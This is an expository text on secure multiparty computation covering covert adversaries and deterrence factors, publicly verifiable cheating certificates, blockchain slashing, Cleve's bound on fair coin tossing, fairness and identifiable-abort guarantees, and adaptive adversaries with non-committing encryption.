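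Aumann and Lindell rejected defining a covert adversary as one whose messages look just like an honest party's. A party that should toss a fair coin but reports 1 twice as often as 0 behaves differently from an honest party, yet no single toss proves that it cheated. The definition would also give no protection against an adversary willing to accept a one-in-a-million risk of detection.

Aumann and Lindell's definition covers every adversary, however reckless, and makes the protocol responsible for detection. The honest parties must be able to announce which party cheated, and they must never accuse an honest one. The required rate of detection is proportional to how often the adversary cheats. If ε, the minimum chance of catching a cheating party when it cheats, is 1/2, then a party that cheats in one run out of 100 must be caught in at least one run out of 200 on average.

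There are three formulations of this idea, from weakest to strongest.

| Formulation | Can the decision to cheat depend on the honest party's input? | What does a caught cheater keep? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed simulation | Yes | Possibly what it learned |
| Explicit cheat | No | Every honest party's input |
| Strong explicit cheat | No | Nothing |

In the failed-simulation formulation, the simulator's output may sometimes be distinguishable from the real run, but the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε times the probability that a test distinguishes the two. This allows detection to depend on an honest party's private input. Suppose a seller offers two encrypted market reports by oblivious transfer, with a working key for the first and a useless key for the second. The customer detects the fraud exactly when they want the second report. The protocol can meet this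 definition even with ε = 1, although the seller learns from a complaint which report the customer wanted.

The explicit-cheat formulation closes the gap by adding a "cheat" instruction to the ideal model. The adversary must decide whether to use it before learning anything. If it does, the trusted party gives it all the honest parties' inputs, then announces the cheating with probability ε. If the trusted party makes no announcement, the adversary also chooses the honest parties' outputs.

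In the strong version, the cheater receives the inputs only if it escapes detection. Aumann and Lindell compare the difference to bank robbery, which is more tempting if robbers can keep the money even when caught. When ε is 1, the strong version is equivalent to ordinary malicious security with abort. The explicit-cheat version is not, because the cheater still learns everyone's inputs despite being caught.

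### Opening every circuit but one

Aumann and Lindell's two-party protocol satisfies the strong formulation. The maker sends ℓ garbled circuits, the evaluator picks one at random to run, and the maker opens all the others. A maker who spoils one circuit goes undetected only if the evaluator picks that circuit to run, which happens with probability 1/ℓ.

The maker can also spoil labels in the oblivious transfers. As in other cut-and-choose protocols, the evaluator therefore splits each input bit into m random shares, and the maker learns nothing about the bit unless it spoils a label in all m transfers. Any m − 1 of the shares are independent coin tosses, so they all avoid the spoiled labels with probability only 2^(−m+1). If the evaluator does receive a spoiled label, it recognises it when the maker opens the circuit that the label belongs to. It therefore catches this attack with probability

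ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(−m+1)),

which is the deterrence factor of the whole protocol, provided that the oblivious transfers have at least the same one.

With three circuits and three shares, ε is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ten of each, ε is 9/10 × 511/512, or about 0.9. A designer can also reach 0.9 with 25 circuits and five shares, which halves the number of oblivious transfers but takes two and a half times as many circuits.

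This method is inefficient for higher values of ε, because the chance of escape falls only in inverse proportion to the number of circuits, and reaching 0.99 takes more than 100 circuits. In Lindell's later protocol, a cheater must guess the evaluator's coin toss for every circuit, so s circuits give ε = 1 − 2^(−s+1). Eight circuits are enough for 0.99, compared with 24 in an earlier protocol that used a majority vote, and 11 are enough for 0.999.

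### When cheating does not pay

Suppose successful cheating gains a company g more than an honest run would, and being caught costs it a penalty L. If the company keeps its gain even when caught, it gains g every time and pays L with probability ε. Its expected profit from cheating is g − εL, so cheating doesn't pay if

εL > g.

If the company gains nothing when caught, it gains g only with probability 1 − ε. The expected profit is (1 − ε)g − εL, and cheating doesn't pay if

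εL > (1 − ε)g.

Suppose the rival's bid is worth $1 million to the company and ε is 1/2. If the company keeps what it learned even when caught, the penalty must exceed $2 million to deter cheating. If it learns nothing when caught, any penalty above $1 million is enough. As ε approaches 1, the minimum penalty falls towards $1 million in the first case and zero in the second.

| Deterrence factor | Penalty needed if a caught cheater keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it gains nothing |
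|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 2g | more than g |
| 0.9 | more than 1.11g | more than 0.11g |
| 0.99 | more than 1.01g | more than 0.01g |

If a protocol meets only the explicit-cheat formulation, a penalty smaller than the gain never deters a cheater who wants the other party's secrets, even if detection is certain. Under the strong formulation, a designer can make up for a small penalty by checking more circuits.

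### Evidence that convinces outsiders

The penalty may be small if only the victim knows about the cheating. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) points out that a victim of a covert adversary can't prove the cheating to a judge, because anyone could fabricate the record of a protocol run. This matters most when a powerful company deals with an individual citizen, because nobody has to believe the citizen's accusation.

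Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, in *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, give the example of a large company that regularly runs secure computations with its customers. Suppose each of 1,000 customers brings in $50 and a customer's secret is worth $100. If cheating is caught with probability ε = 1/2, losing the one customer who detects it is too small a penalty to deter the company. If that customer could convince the other 999 that the company had cheated, the company might lose $50,000.

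Asharov and Orlandi therefore proposed publicly verifiable covert security, in which a party that detects cheating obtains a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate must not reveal the victim's input, and nobody must be able to forge one against an honest party. They write the condition for deterrence as ε > g/(g + L), which rearranges the second inequality above. If private detection makes the cheater's loss L equal to its hoped-for gain g, ε must exceed 1/2, but if public exposure raises the loss to nine times the gain, ε only has to exceed 1/10. In practice the lower threshold saves a limited amount of work, since even the smallest check needs two circuits, one to open and one to run.

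Signing every message isn't enough to produce such a certificate, because a maker who is asked to open a bad circuit can stop responding, leaving the evaluator with a suspicion but no signed evidence. Asharov and Orlandi solve this with signed oblivious transfer. The maker prepares a reply to every choice the evaluator could make, and the evaluator receives the reply to its actual choice with the maker's signature. Because the maker doesn't learn the choice, a cheating maker must either quit before the transfer or risk handing over signed proof that it cheated. The signature also covers the evaluator's choice. Otherwise the maker could offer the same harmless reply for every choice, and the evaluator couldn't show that it had asked for a different one.

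Hong, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, found a simpler method that uses ordinary oblivious transfer:

1. For each copy of the protocol, the maker derives all its random choices from a short random number, the seed. The evaluator commits to a seed of its own for each copy.
2. The evaluator obtains the maker's seeds for all the copies but one by oblivious transfer. The maker doesn't know which one is missing.
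3. The parties run the copies up to the point where the maker has committed to its garbled circuits. The evaluator uses its real input only in the copy whose seed it lacks, and zeros in the others.
4. The maker signs a record of each copy, including the evaluator's commitment.
5. The evaluator recomputes what the maker should have sent in the copies it can check. If something differs, the signed record and the evaluator's own seed for that copy form the certificate.

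A judge can use the certificate to repeat the calculation. The evaluator can't frame the maker by inventing messages, because the maker has signed the real ones and the evaluator has committed to its seed. The certificate reveals no private input, since the checked copies contain only zeros.

The certificate is 354 bytes long, whatever the circuit's size. At ε = 1/2, the protocol adds 20–40% overhead over the best semi-honest protocols. The maker sends only the circuit that the evaluator will run and short commitments to the other circuits, which the evaluator can regenerate from their seeds. The seeds also let the evaluator check the labels in the oblivious transfers, so Hong and colleagues avoid splitting the input bits.

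Full malicious security also has much less overhead than it used to. Cui and colleagues' second version sends only about 17% more data per AND gate than a semi-honest garbled circuit. The covert model therefore no longer saves much traffic for this kind of protocol, though it may still save computing time.

Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin extended public verifiability to protocols that don't use garbled circuits, such as the preparation phase of SPDZ. This phase has no private inputs, so the parties can run it several times and open some of the runs. Both parties check each other, and at least one run must stay unopened, so each can check fewer than half of the runs. With five runs, for example, each party checks two and catches a single bad run with probability 2/5.

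### Deposits and stake penalties

Public evidence of cheating does little to deter someone who can return under a new name. *Financially Backed Covert Security*, by Faust, Hazay and colleagues, therefore requires every party to pay a deposit before the protocol starts. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money, checks any proof that a party cheated. If the proof is valid, the contract destroys the cheater's deposit.

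Users pay a fee for every step a smart contract computes, so having it repeat a whole run would be far too expensive. In most versions of the scheme, the parties sign commitments to their internal state after each round, and the contract recomputes only the disputed step. In another version, the parties have no shared record of their messages, so the accuser and the accused search for the first message they disagree about, halving the range each time. Searching a million messages this way takes about 20 steps.

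Proof-of-stake blockchains such as Ethereum also use deposits. Validators, who vote on new blocks, must each lock up money as a stake. If a validator signs two contradictory votes, anyone can submit both signatures to the blockchain, which then takes away part or all of the stake. This penalty is called slashing.

Slashing relies on the same overlap of quorums as PBFT. With 3f + 1 validators, two contradictory decisions have at least f + 1 voters in common. An honest validator never votes for both, so the signatures identify more than a third of the validators as dishonest. A Byzantine agreement protocol that can identify them is called accountable. It needs digital signatures instead of PBFT's authentication codes, and it needs rules about how validators may change their votes in later rounds, since an honest PBFT replica can have a good reason to support a different request after a change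 of primary.

A contradictory vote on a blockchain is easier to prove than a badly garbled circuit. The voter's signatures on the two conflicting votes are sufficient proof, and detection is practically certain once both are public, whereas the evaluator of a garbled circuit catches a cheater only with probability ε. However, a single dishonest party can cheat in a two-party computation, while breaking agreement on a blockchain takes more than a third of the stake.

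The same calculation applies to stake. Suppose validators have deposited $30 billion. Attackers who make the blockchain contradict itself risk losing at least $10 billion, but they may keep whatever they gained, for instance by spending the same coins twice. With ε close to 1, the attack doesn't pay unless it earns more than about $10 billion. This assumes that withdrawals take long enough for someone to submit the evidence before the attackers can remove their stake.

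Deposits are harder to use against validators who fail to vote than against those who cast contradictory votes, because a missing vote may be due to a slow network and nobody can prove otherwise. Ethereum therefore fines absent validators much less.

### Large gains, indifferent cheaters and false accusations

A single very large gain can outweigh any realistic penalty. If being caught costs a company $10 million and ε is 0.9, the strong formulation deters it from cheating for gains of up to $90 million, but a secret about a takeover might be worth $500 million. Aumann and Lindell don't assume that the risk of being caught always deters cheating, and they intend designers to adjust ε to the circumstances. Raising ε to 0.99 raises the limit to $990 million.

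The calculation also ignores the victim's loss. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2023) object that when cheating goes undetected, the honest party has no guarantee that its input stays private or that its result is correct. A leak of medical records could harm patients far more than it benefits the cheater, and destroying the cheater's deposit doesn't compensate them. Liu and colleagues propose a variant that limits what an undetected cheater can learn and keeps the result correct.

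Some cheaters lose nothing by being caught. One may be a company about to close, or an intruder who has taken over an honest company's machine, so that the penalty falls on that company. L is then zero, and neither inequality can hold, however large ε is. Aumann and Lindell's definition does not depend on the cheater's motives, so the honest parties are still guaranteed to detect such a cheater with probability ε. But the risk of detection does not deter the cheater, who succeeds with probability up to 1 − ε. Someone who expects such an opponent needs an ε so close to 1 that the protocol is in effect secure against malicious parties.

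Deterrence also depends on accusations being reliable. The definition rules out accusing a party that follows the protocol, since real cheaters could otherwise blame an error in the protocol. But the basic version of Aumann and Lindell's protocol counts a maker as a cheater if it stops responding when asked to open circuits, and honest computers sometimes crash. Aumann and Lindell reply that a party can save its input, random numbers and incoming messages to disk, then restart where it left off. They would find it highly suspicious if a crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment. That suspicion is reasonable for one run between two companies, but among millions of runs, a few honest parties will crash and lose their disks at that moment.

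They also offer a version that never counts a crash as cheating. As in signed oblivious transfer, the maker doesn't learn which circuits the evaluator will open, so it can't wait to quit until it is asked to open a circuit it built incorrectly. This version needs oblivious transfers with full malicious security.

Even a valid certificate proves only that a party sent a wrong message. A programming error can produce the same evidence as fraud. Similarly, an operator who accidentally runs a validator's backup machine alongside the main one may sign contradictory votes and lose part of the stake.

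Repeated cheating makes detection more likely. At ε = 1/2, a party that cheats ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being caught. But repetition doesn't change the penalty needed to deter cheating. A party that cheats until it is caught succeeds (1 − ε)/ε times on average, so if it gains nothing from the last attempt, its expected total gain is (1 − ε)g/ε. The penalty L exceeds this gain exactly when εL > (1 − ε)g, which is the same condition as for a single attempt.

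A long relationship can increase the penalty, because a cheater who is caught also loses future business with the victim. This loss shrinks as the relationship nears its end, so a company that never cheated during ten years of joint computations may still find it worthwhile to cheat in the last computation. A deposit that stays locked until after that computation avoids this problem.

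## Tossing a coin with someone who may walk away

Two parties can't toss a perfectly fair coin, whatever protocol they use, because one of them can see the result first and walk away.

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, posed the problem with a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the phone to decide who gets the car. If Alice just tossed a coin and announced that Bob had lost, he would have no reason to believe her. With a commitment, the toss takes three messages:

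1. Alice picks a random bit and sends Bob a commitment to it.
2. Bob guesses the bit.
3. Alice opens the commitment. Bob gets the car if he guessed right, and otherwise Alice does.

Alice can't change her bit after hearing the guess, and Bob can't read it before guessing, so each has an even chance if they both finish. However, Alice knows the result as soon as she hears the guess, and she can hang up if she has lost. If she does this whenever she loses, and Bob then tosses a coin by himself, she wins half of those tosses. Her total chance of getting the car is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

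The couple could agree that whoever quits loses the car. Blum foresaw that they would then argue about who had quit, since Alice could say the guess never arrived and Bob could say Alice never opened her commitment. He had them sign their messages so that a judge could force them to finish. The forfeit rule also works only if everyone knows which result each party wants. When computers toss a coin to choose a leader for their network, a party that quits may have been trying to get either result, so the others can't tell which one would make it lose.

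Semi-honest parties don't have this problem. Alice could toss the coin herself and tell Bob the result, because by assumption she reports it truthfully and never hangs up. But she can cheat with only a small departure from semi-honest behaviour. *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Cohen and Lindell, 2016) calls an adversary "fail-stop" if it follows the protocol but may stop early. A fail-stop Alice never sends a false message, so signatures and zero-knowledge proofs can't prevent this kind of cheating, and when she stops, she looks to Bob like a machine that has crashed.

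### Why extra rounds help so little

Alice and Bob could toss 101 coins and let the majority decide, with Bob tossing the remaining coins himself if Alice quits. Suppose Alice quits only if the first 100 tosses are tied and the last one goes against her. The first 100 are tied only about 8% of the time, so her chance of getting the car rises from 50% to about 52%. Four times as many tosses would halve this gain. Cryptographers call the distance from 50% the bias. If such a protocol has r rounds, and both parties send a message in each round, its bias is of order 1/√r.

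Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no r-round protocol can reduce the bias below order 1/r. The proof uses each party's fallback, the bit it would output if the other party quit at that moment. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent, so if they are fair they match with probability 1/2. At the end they always match. Each of the 2r messages can change the recipient's fallback, so at least one message must raise the probability of a match by 1/(4r) or more.

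Suppose Alice is about to send that message. Her own fallback is a, and the message will change Bob's from b to b′. If she wants Bob to output 1, she sends the message and then quits if a is 1, and quits without sending it if a is 0. If she wants him to output 0, she does the opposite. The success probabilities of these two strategies add up to

Pr[a = b′] + Pr[a ≠ b] = 1 + Pr[a = b′] − Pr[a = b] ≥ 1 + 1/(4r).

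So at least one of them succeeds with probability 1/2 + 1/(8r) or more. If Bob sends the message, he can do the same to Alice. Cleve's exact bound on the bias is 1/(8r + 2), because the initial fallbacks might not be fair.

The cheater only has to run the honest program and choose when to stop, so no cryptographic assumption prevents the attack. Reducing the bias to 2⁻⁴⁰ would take at least 2³⁷ rounds, or about 137 billion. At one millisecond per round, a toss would take more than four years. By comparison, Lindell's cut-and-choose protocol reaches an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ with 40 circuits. Cleve's bound also applies to larger groups if half of the parties may be malicious, since that half can act together as Alice and the others as Bob.

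For more than 20 years, the best r-round two-party protocols had a bias of order 1/√r. Cleve and Impagliazzo had shown that protocols that use commitments only as a black box can't do better. In 2009, *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, reduced the bias to order 1/r by using oblivious transfer. In their simplest version, a preliminary computation secretly picks one of the r rounds at random, and each party receives one bit per round. Before the secret round, the two parties' bits are random and unrelated. From the secret round on, both parties receive the same bit, which is the result. If one party quits, the other uses the last bit it received.

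Alice gains only by quitting in the secret round, when she has received the result and Bob hasn't. If she quits earlier, Bob is left with a random bit that she knows nothing about, and if she quits later, he already has the result. Her chance of picking the secret round is at most 1/r, and Bob's old bit differs from the result half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). An improved version also randomises who receives each bit first, which reduces the bias to about 1/(4r). With 100 rounds, a cheater can raise its chance of winning to about 50.25% in the improved version, and Cleve's bound shows that no protocol of that length can keep it below 50.12%.

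### Four guarantees

Because of Cleve's theorem, cryptographers usually settle for security with abort when half or more of the parties may be malicious. Cohen and Lindell compare this guarantee with several stronger ones.

| Guarantee | Can a cheater deny the honest parties a result? | Can it do so after seeing the result? | Do the honest parties learn who cheated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
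| Identifiable abort | Yes | Yes | Yes, they agree on at least one cheater |
| Fairness | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Guaranteed output delivery | No | No | Not necessarily |

In an online poker game that provides only security with abort, a player who is dealt a bad hand can stop the deal. A protocol can be fair without guaranteeing output delivery. For example, a protocol with guaranteed delivery loses that guarantee if it adds a first step in which every party must announce that it is ready, because any party can then stop the run by staying silent. The protocol is still fair, because that party has learned nothing at that point.

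With two parties, fairness is enough to guarantee the honest party a result. If one party quits, the other knows who quit and can compute the function with a default value in place of the quitter's input. In a larger group, the honest parties may not know whose input to replace. In an election, for example, replacing an honest voter's input could change the outcome. A protocol that is fair and identifies a cheater whenever it aborts can be converted into one that guarantees a result.

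The next table shows which guarantees are possible against malicious parties with limited computing power. Digital signatures can provide the broadcast channel if the parties know one another's public keys in advance.

| Malicious parties | With a broadcast channel | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | Guaranteed delivery for every function | Guaranteed delivery for every function |
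| At least a third, but fewer than half | Guaranteed delivery for every function | Fairness for every function, guaranteed delivery for some |
| Half or more | Identifiable abort for every function, fairness for some | Security with abort for every function, fairness for some |

Three parties can't, for example, guarantee delivery of the result of a majority vote without broadcast, even if only one of them may cheat. If they could, they could also solve the Byzantine generals' problem for three generals with one traitor, which is impossible. The commander would send an order to both lieutenants, and all three would enter the order they had sent or received into the vote. A loyal commander's order would always win, and if the commander were the traitor, both lieutenants would still get the same result.

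### Functions that two parties can compute fairly

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute AND and OR fairly, and can also compare two bids fairly if the number of possible bids is small. For about 20 years before that, most cryptographers had taken Cleve's theorem to mean that two parties could compute nothing of interest fairly. The theorem does rule out XOR, because two parties who could compute it fairly could toss a fair coin by each entering a random bit.

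Suppose the bids are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the second company wins ties. After a preliminary computation, the protocol has 100 rounds, and each company learns the result in the round that matches its own bid. If one company quits before the other knows the result, the remaining company assumes that the quitter's bid was the number of the last round in which the quitter received a message.

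If the first company bid 70 and the second bid 90, the first learns in round 70 that it has lost. If it then quits in round 75, the second company assumes a bid of 75 and still finds that its 90 wins. In general, a company that still has no result in a given round must have bid at least that round's number, so it wins against both the quitter's real bid and the assumed one. If the first company quits in round 50, it has learned nothing, and the second company treats its bid as 50. The first company could have entered 50 honestly, so it gains nothing that it couldn't have gained in the ideal model.

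The protocol needs as many rounds as there are possible bids, so it isn't practical when bids can go up to a billion. It works for any function that has few possible inputs and doesn't contain an "embedded XOR", meaning two inputs for each party whose four results form the XOR table. Gordon and colleagues found a second protocol that is fair even for some functions with an embedded XOR.

Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, in *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, later determined exactly which functions have fair protocols when both parties receive the same one-bit result and there are finitely many possible inputs. The function's outputs are written in a grid, with one party's inputs as rows and the other's as columns. A fair protocol exists exactly when either the rows or the columns can be given weights, possibly negative, that add up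 to 1 and make the weighted sum all zeros or all ones. The table shows one of their examples.

| First party's input | Second party's input: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AND passes the test because one of its rows is all zeros. XOR fails. Its rows are 0, 1 and 1, 0, and the only weights that make both columns equal are 1/2 and 1/2, which give halves instead of zeros or ones. A fair protocol for a function that fails the test would let two parties fairly generate related random bits, which a generalisation of Cleve's theorem rules out. Asharov found that a very large number of functions have fair protocols, including testing whether one party's item is on the other's list and whether two lists have anything in common.

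For other functions, two parties can reveal the result little by little, which is called gradual release. If one quits, both can work out the rest with a similar amount of computing. This is only partial fairness, and it favours the party with the faster computer.

### Sharing the result before anyone reads it

A group with an honest majority can avoid Cleve's attack by secret-sharing the result before anyone reads it. The parties first run a computation with identifiable abort that gives each of them a share of the result. Any n − t shares are enough to recover it, and fewer reveal nothing. If the computation aborts, the parties expel the cheater and start again. Nobody has learned the result at this stage, so a cheater can't base its decision to quit on it. Once everyone has a share, up to t cheaters can withhold theirs, but the honest parties still have the n − t shares needed to recover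 the result. The cheaters can't read the result early as long as t is less than n − t, meaning fewer than half of the parties are malicious.

The same construction explains why Alon and colleagues need 2t + h to be less than n when t parties are malicious and h of the honest parties are curious. The malicious parties may send their shares to the curious ones, so t + h must be less than n − t. Each additional malicious party raises the minimum group size by two, and each additional curious party raises it by one. A group with two malicious and three curious parties needs at least eight members, and one with five malicious parties and no curious ones needs at least 11.

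Telling honest parties to delete any shares they shouldn't have received doesn't solve the problem, because a cheater can hide information in messages that the protocol requires. Alon and colleagues also show why three parties aren't enough to protect against one malicious party and one curious one. For some functions, there is always a round at which the malicious and curious parties together know more about the result than the curious and third parties do together. The malicious party quits in that round and later sends the curious party everything it has received. The curious party can then work out a result that the third party never gets, though the malicious party may learn nothing from the attack.

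The same reasoning about shares limits what a single protocol can do if nobody knows how many parties will cheat. Ishai, Katz, Kushilevitz, Lindell and Petrank (2011) proved in *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* that, in general, no single protocol can both guarantee delivery when most parties are honest and provide security with abort when most are not. Guaranteeing delivery against t malicious parties and providing security with abort against a larger number s is possible for every function only if t + s is less than n, the total number of parties. The shares described above give the same condition, because s cheaters can read the result early unless s is less than n − t.

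| Malicious parties, out of five, against which delivery is guaranteed | Most malicious parties against which security with abort is possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |

A group of five therefore has to decide in advance which risk matters more. A protocol that guarantees a result despite any two cheaters may let three cheaters read the inputs or falsify the result. If the group instead chooses one that keeps the inputs private and the result correct against four cheaters, any one member can stop the computation.

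### Repeated aborts

Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas point out in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* that a single party can repeatedly abort SPDZ and similar protocols, denying everyone a result, without being accused. Small, closed groups can often tolerate this risk because their members can investigate outside the protocol. The risk is more serious in open systems such as blockchains, where strangers may jointly sign payments.

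With identifiable abort, the honest parties can expel a cheater after each failed run, so t cheaters can cause at most t failures, provided they cannot rejoin under new names. The GMW compiler provides identifiable abort if the parties broadcast their messages and proofs, since everyone can then see whose proof failed.

Cheaters can still bias the result even if the group expels them. Suppose a group tosses a coin, expels anyone who quits and tosses again. Three cheaters who want the same result can each cancel one unfavourable toss by quitting, so they have a 15/16 chance of getting it, failing only if four tosses in a row go against them.

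Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, found a more efficient way to identify cheaters than proving every message correct. The parties commit to their random choices, and if a run fails, they reveal some of these choices in a fixed order so that the honest parties can show they didn't cheat. This suits preparation phases like SPDZ's, which use no private inputs, because the parties can discard the random numbers after a failure. By the paper's estimate, the method adds about 50% to the traffic and three rounds if nobody aborts, and about 100% and six rounds if somebody does.

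They also adapted a protocol for the threshold signatures that cryptocurrency wallets use. Under Lindell17's rule, the parties must abandon the key after a failed signature, so one cheater could permanently lock the account. In the adapted protocol, cheating during signing stops only that signature and identifies a cheater. If enough parties remain, they can keep using the same key and sign the payment without the cheater.

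## An adversary that chooses its victims as it goes

If an adversary can corrupt t parties, it matters whether it chooses them before or during the run. A static adversary chooses them before the protocol starts. An adaptive adversary corrupts parties during the run and can base each choice on everything it has seen so far. A mobile adversary can also leave one party and move to another, so it controls at most t parties at a time but may eventually have controlled all of them. Each type can be semi-honest or malicious, because the timing of a corruption is separate from what a corrupted party may do.

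### A publicly announced committee

Large groups often leave the work to a small committee, because traffic grows quickly with the number of participants. Suppose 1,000 parties draw a committee of 20 at random and publish the names, and the adversary can corrupt 100 of the 1,000. If a static adversary has already chosen its 100, the committee contains two of them on average. The probability that it contains exactly k is

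C(100, k) × C(900, 20 − k) / C(1000, 20),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b parties out of a. Adding this up from k = 11 to k = 20 gives 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the adversary gets a majority about once in two million draws.

An adaptive adversary waits for the committee announcement, then corrupts 11 of the 20 members. It succeeds every time and can corrupt 89 more parties on later committees.

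*Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) uses a similar example. A dealer splits a secret among a small committee so that recovering it takes every member's share, then publishes the list of members. With the numbers above, a static adversary holds all 20 shares with probability 1.6 × 10⁻²¹, while an adaptive one can always collect them without corrupting the dealer.

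### Members who learn privately that they were chosen

*Algorand*, by Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, describes a cryptocurrency that hides its committee members until they have done their work. Each user uses their private key to apply a verifiable random function to a public random seed and the name of the current step. The function produces a number that looks random to everyone else and a proof that the number is correct. The number determines whether the user is on the committee, and the chance of selection is proportional to the money the user holds. Users must choose their keys well before anyone knows the seed, since they could otherwise try many keys until one got them selected.

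The adversary can identify a member only once the member broadcasts its vote with the proof. By then the member's work is over, because each member sends only one message and the next step has a new committee. The committee can change at every step because members keep no secrets except their keys, so anyone who has followed the public messages can take over. The adversary therefore has to choose its victims without knowing who is on the committee, and its odds are roughly those of the static case.

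Those odds would still be too high with 20 members. Byzantine agreement can fail if a third of the committee lies, and seven or more of the 20 are corrupt in about 0.2% of draws. Algorand uses at least four committees per block, so at one block a minute it would probably draw one of these within hours. For ordinary steps, Gilad and colleagues chose committees of about 2,000, which lowers the chance of a bad committee to 5 × 10⁻⁹ if honest users hold 80% of the money. The step that makes a block final uses about 10,000 members. In a test with 50,000 simulated users, Algorand still confirmed a one-megabyte block in about 22 seconds.

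A block doesn't fit into one packet, so a very fast attacker could still notice a user sending the first part and cut that user off before the rest gets out. Gilad and colleagues reply that such an attacker could probably cut off the whole network anyway. An attacker who takes over a member right after it votes also gets its signing key, and can sign a contradictory vote for the same step. Users count only the first vote they receive from each key, which protects only those who received the genuine vote first. A member could prevent the contradictory vote by signing with a one-time key and erasing it before sending the genuine one.

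### Explaining messages already sent

Security against adaptive adversaries is also harder to prove. On an open network, the simulator's fake run must include the ciphertexts that honest parties send one another, although the simulator doesn't know their inputs. If the adversary is static, the simulator can encrypt 0 instead of the real messages, because the adversary will never decrypt those ciphertexts.

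An adaptive adversary may corrupt the sender later, and it then expects to find the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it. Suppose the simulator has already sent an encryption of 0, and receives the real message, 1, only when the adversary corrupts the sender. With ordinary encryption, no choice of random numbers makes the same ciphertext an encryption of 1. The proof therefore fails, although this doesn't mean anyone knows how to attack the protocol.

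BGW is adaptively secure as long as its channels are private, because the adversary sees no ciphertexts. Canetti and colleagues pointed out that the proof for replacing the private channels with ordinary encryption works only for static adversaries. Cryptographers had widely believed that this replacement preserved adaptive security.

A one-time pad, which combines each message bit with a secret random bit by XOR, doesn't have this problem. If the simulator has sent a 1, it can later explain it as an encryption of 0 by claiming that the secret bit was 1, or as an encryption of 1 by claiming that the secret bit was 0. Both claims are equally plausible. However, the pad needs shared keys as long as the messages.

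Canetti and colleagues' solution, non-committing encryption, doesn't require such keys. The sender has two public keys, and the receiver has the private key for only one of them. The simulator has both private keys and can create a dummy ciphertext that decrypts to 0 with one and to 1 with the other. Once the real bit is revealed, the simulator presents the key that gives that bit as the receiver's. Genuine ciphertexts almost never decrypt to different bits under the two keys, so the receiver can rely on them, but no efficient test can distinguish them from dummies. With this encryption in place of private channels, parties can compute any function despite an adaptive adversary that corrupts fewer than a third of them, or fewer than half with a modified protocol.

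Earlier researchers had suggested that parties erase the random numbers they used for encryption after each round, so that the simulator would not have to produce those numbers when a party is corrupted. Canetti and colleagues considered this too optimistic, since operating systems often mark memory as free without overwriting it, and some save snapshots of it.

Uncorrupted parties may also secretly break the rules in ways no outside test can detect. For example, a party told to publish a random number could instead pick one, scramble it with one of two public functions depending on whether its own input is 0 or 1, and publish the result. The published value looks just as random, but it commits the party to its input. If parties may do such things, the standard proof method, in which the simulator runs the attacker's program without looking inside it, can't establish adaptive security for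 any protocol of interest, even with perfectly private channels.

### When static security is enough

Five years later, Canetti, Damgaard and colleagues showed in *On adaptive vs. non-adaptive security of multiparty protocols* that three parties are enough to separate adaptive from static security. Suppose an employer sends one job candidate a yes or no, then sends a second candidate a separate yes or no. The adversary may corrupt the employer and the first candidate, but not the second. This protocol is secure against a static malicious adversary. If the adversary controls the employer, it can send any answers it likes, but this amounts to using a false input, which the ideal model allows. If it controls only the first candidate, it sees only that candidate's answer.

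An adaptive adversary can corrupt the first candidate and read the first answer. If that answer is yes, the adversary corrupts the employer and changes the second answer to no. In the ideal model, the trusted party has both answers before either candidate receives one, so an adversary that waits to see the first answer can no longer change the second. The protocol is insecure because it reveals information before all the inputs are fixed. BGW and many other protocols fix the inputs first.

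The table shows when adaptive security is a stronger requirement than static security.

| Adversary | Conditions | Is adaptive security stronger? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Usual definition, at least three parties | Yes |
| Malicious | Dodis, Micali and Rogaway's definition | No |
| Semi-honest | Few parties | No |
| Semi-honest | Many parties | Yes, unless security is perfect and the simulator has unlimited computing power |

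Dodis, Micali and Rogaway's definition requires every input to be settled by a fixed round, before the adversary learns any results. It also puts no limit on the simulator's computing time.

With few parties and a semi-honest adversary, the simulator can work by trial and error. The adversary doesn't change messages, so it loses nothing by waiting until the run is over and then corrupting parties one at a time. Before each new corruption, the simulator generates fake views of the parties corrupted so far until it finds views that would have led the adversary to corrupt exactly those parties. The search time grows with the number of sets of parties the adversary could corrupt. Ten parties have at most 1,024 such sets, but 100 parties can have more than 10³⁰. The result is useful for systems that split a signing key among a few machines, but only if the machines follow the protocol.

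### Refreshing a shared secret

In *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), Ostrovsky and Yung introduced the mobile adversary, which models a virus spreading through a network. In each round it may infect up to a fixed fraction of the machines, and over time it may infect all of them. When it leaves a machine, the machine restarts with a clean copy of its program and new random numbers. Without new random numbers, an adversary that had read the old ones could predict all the machine's later choices.

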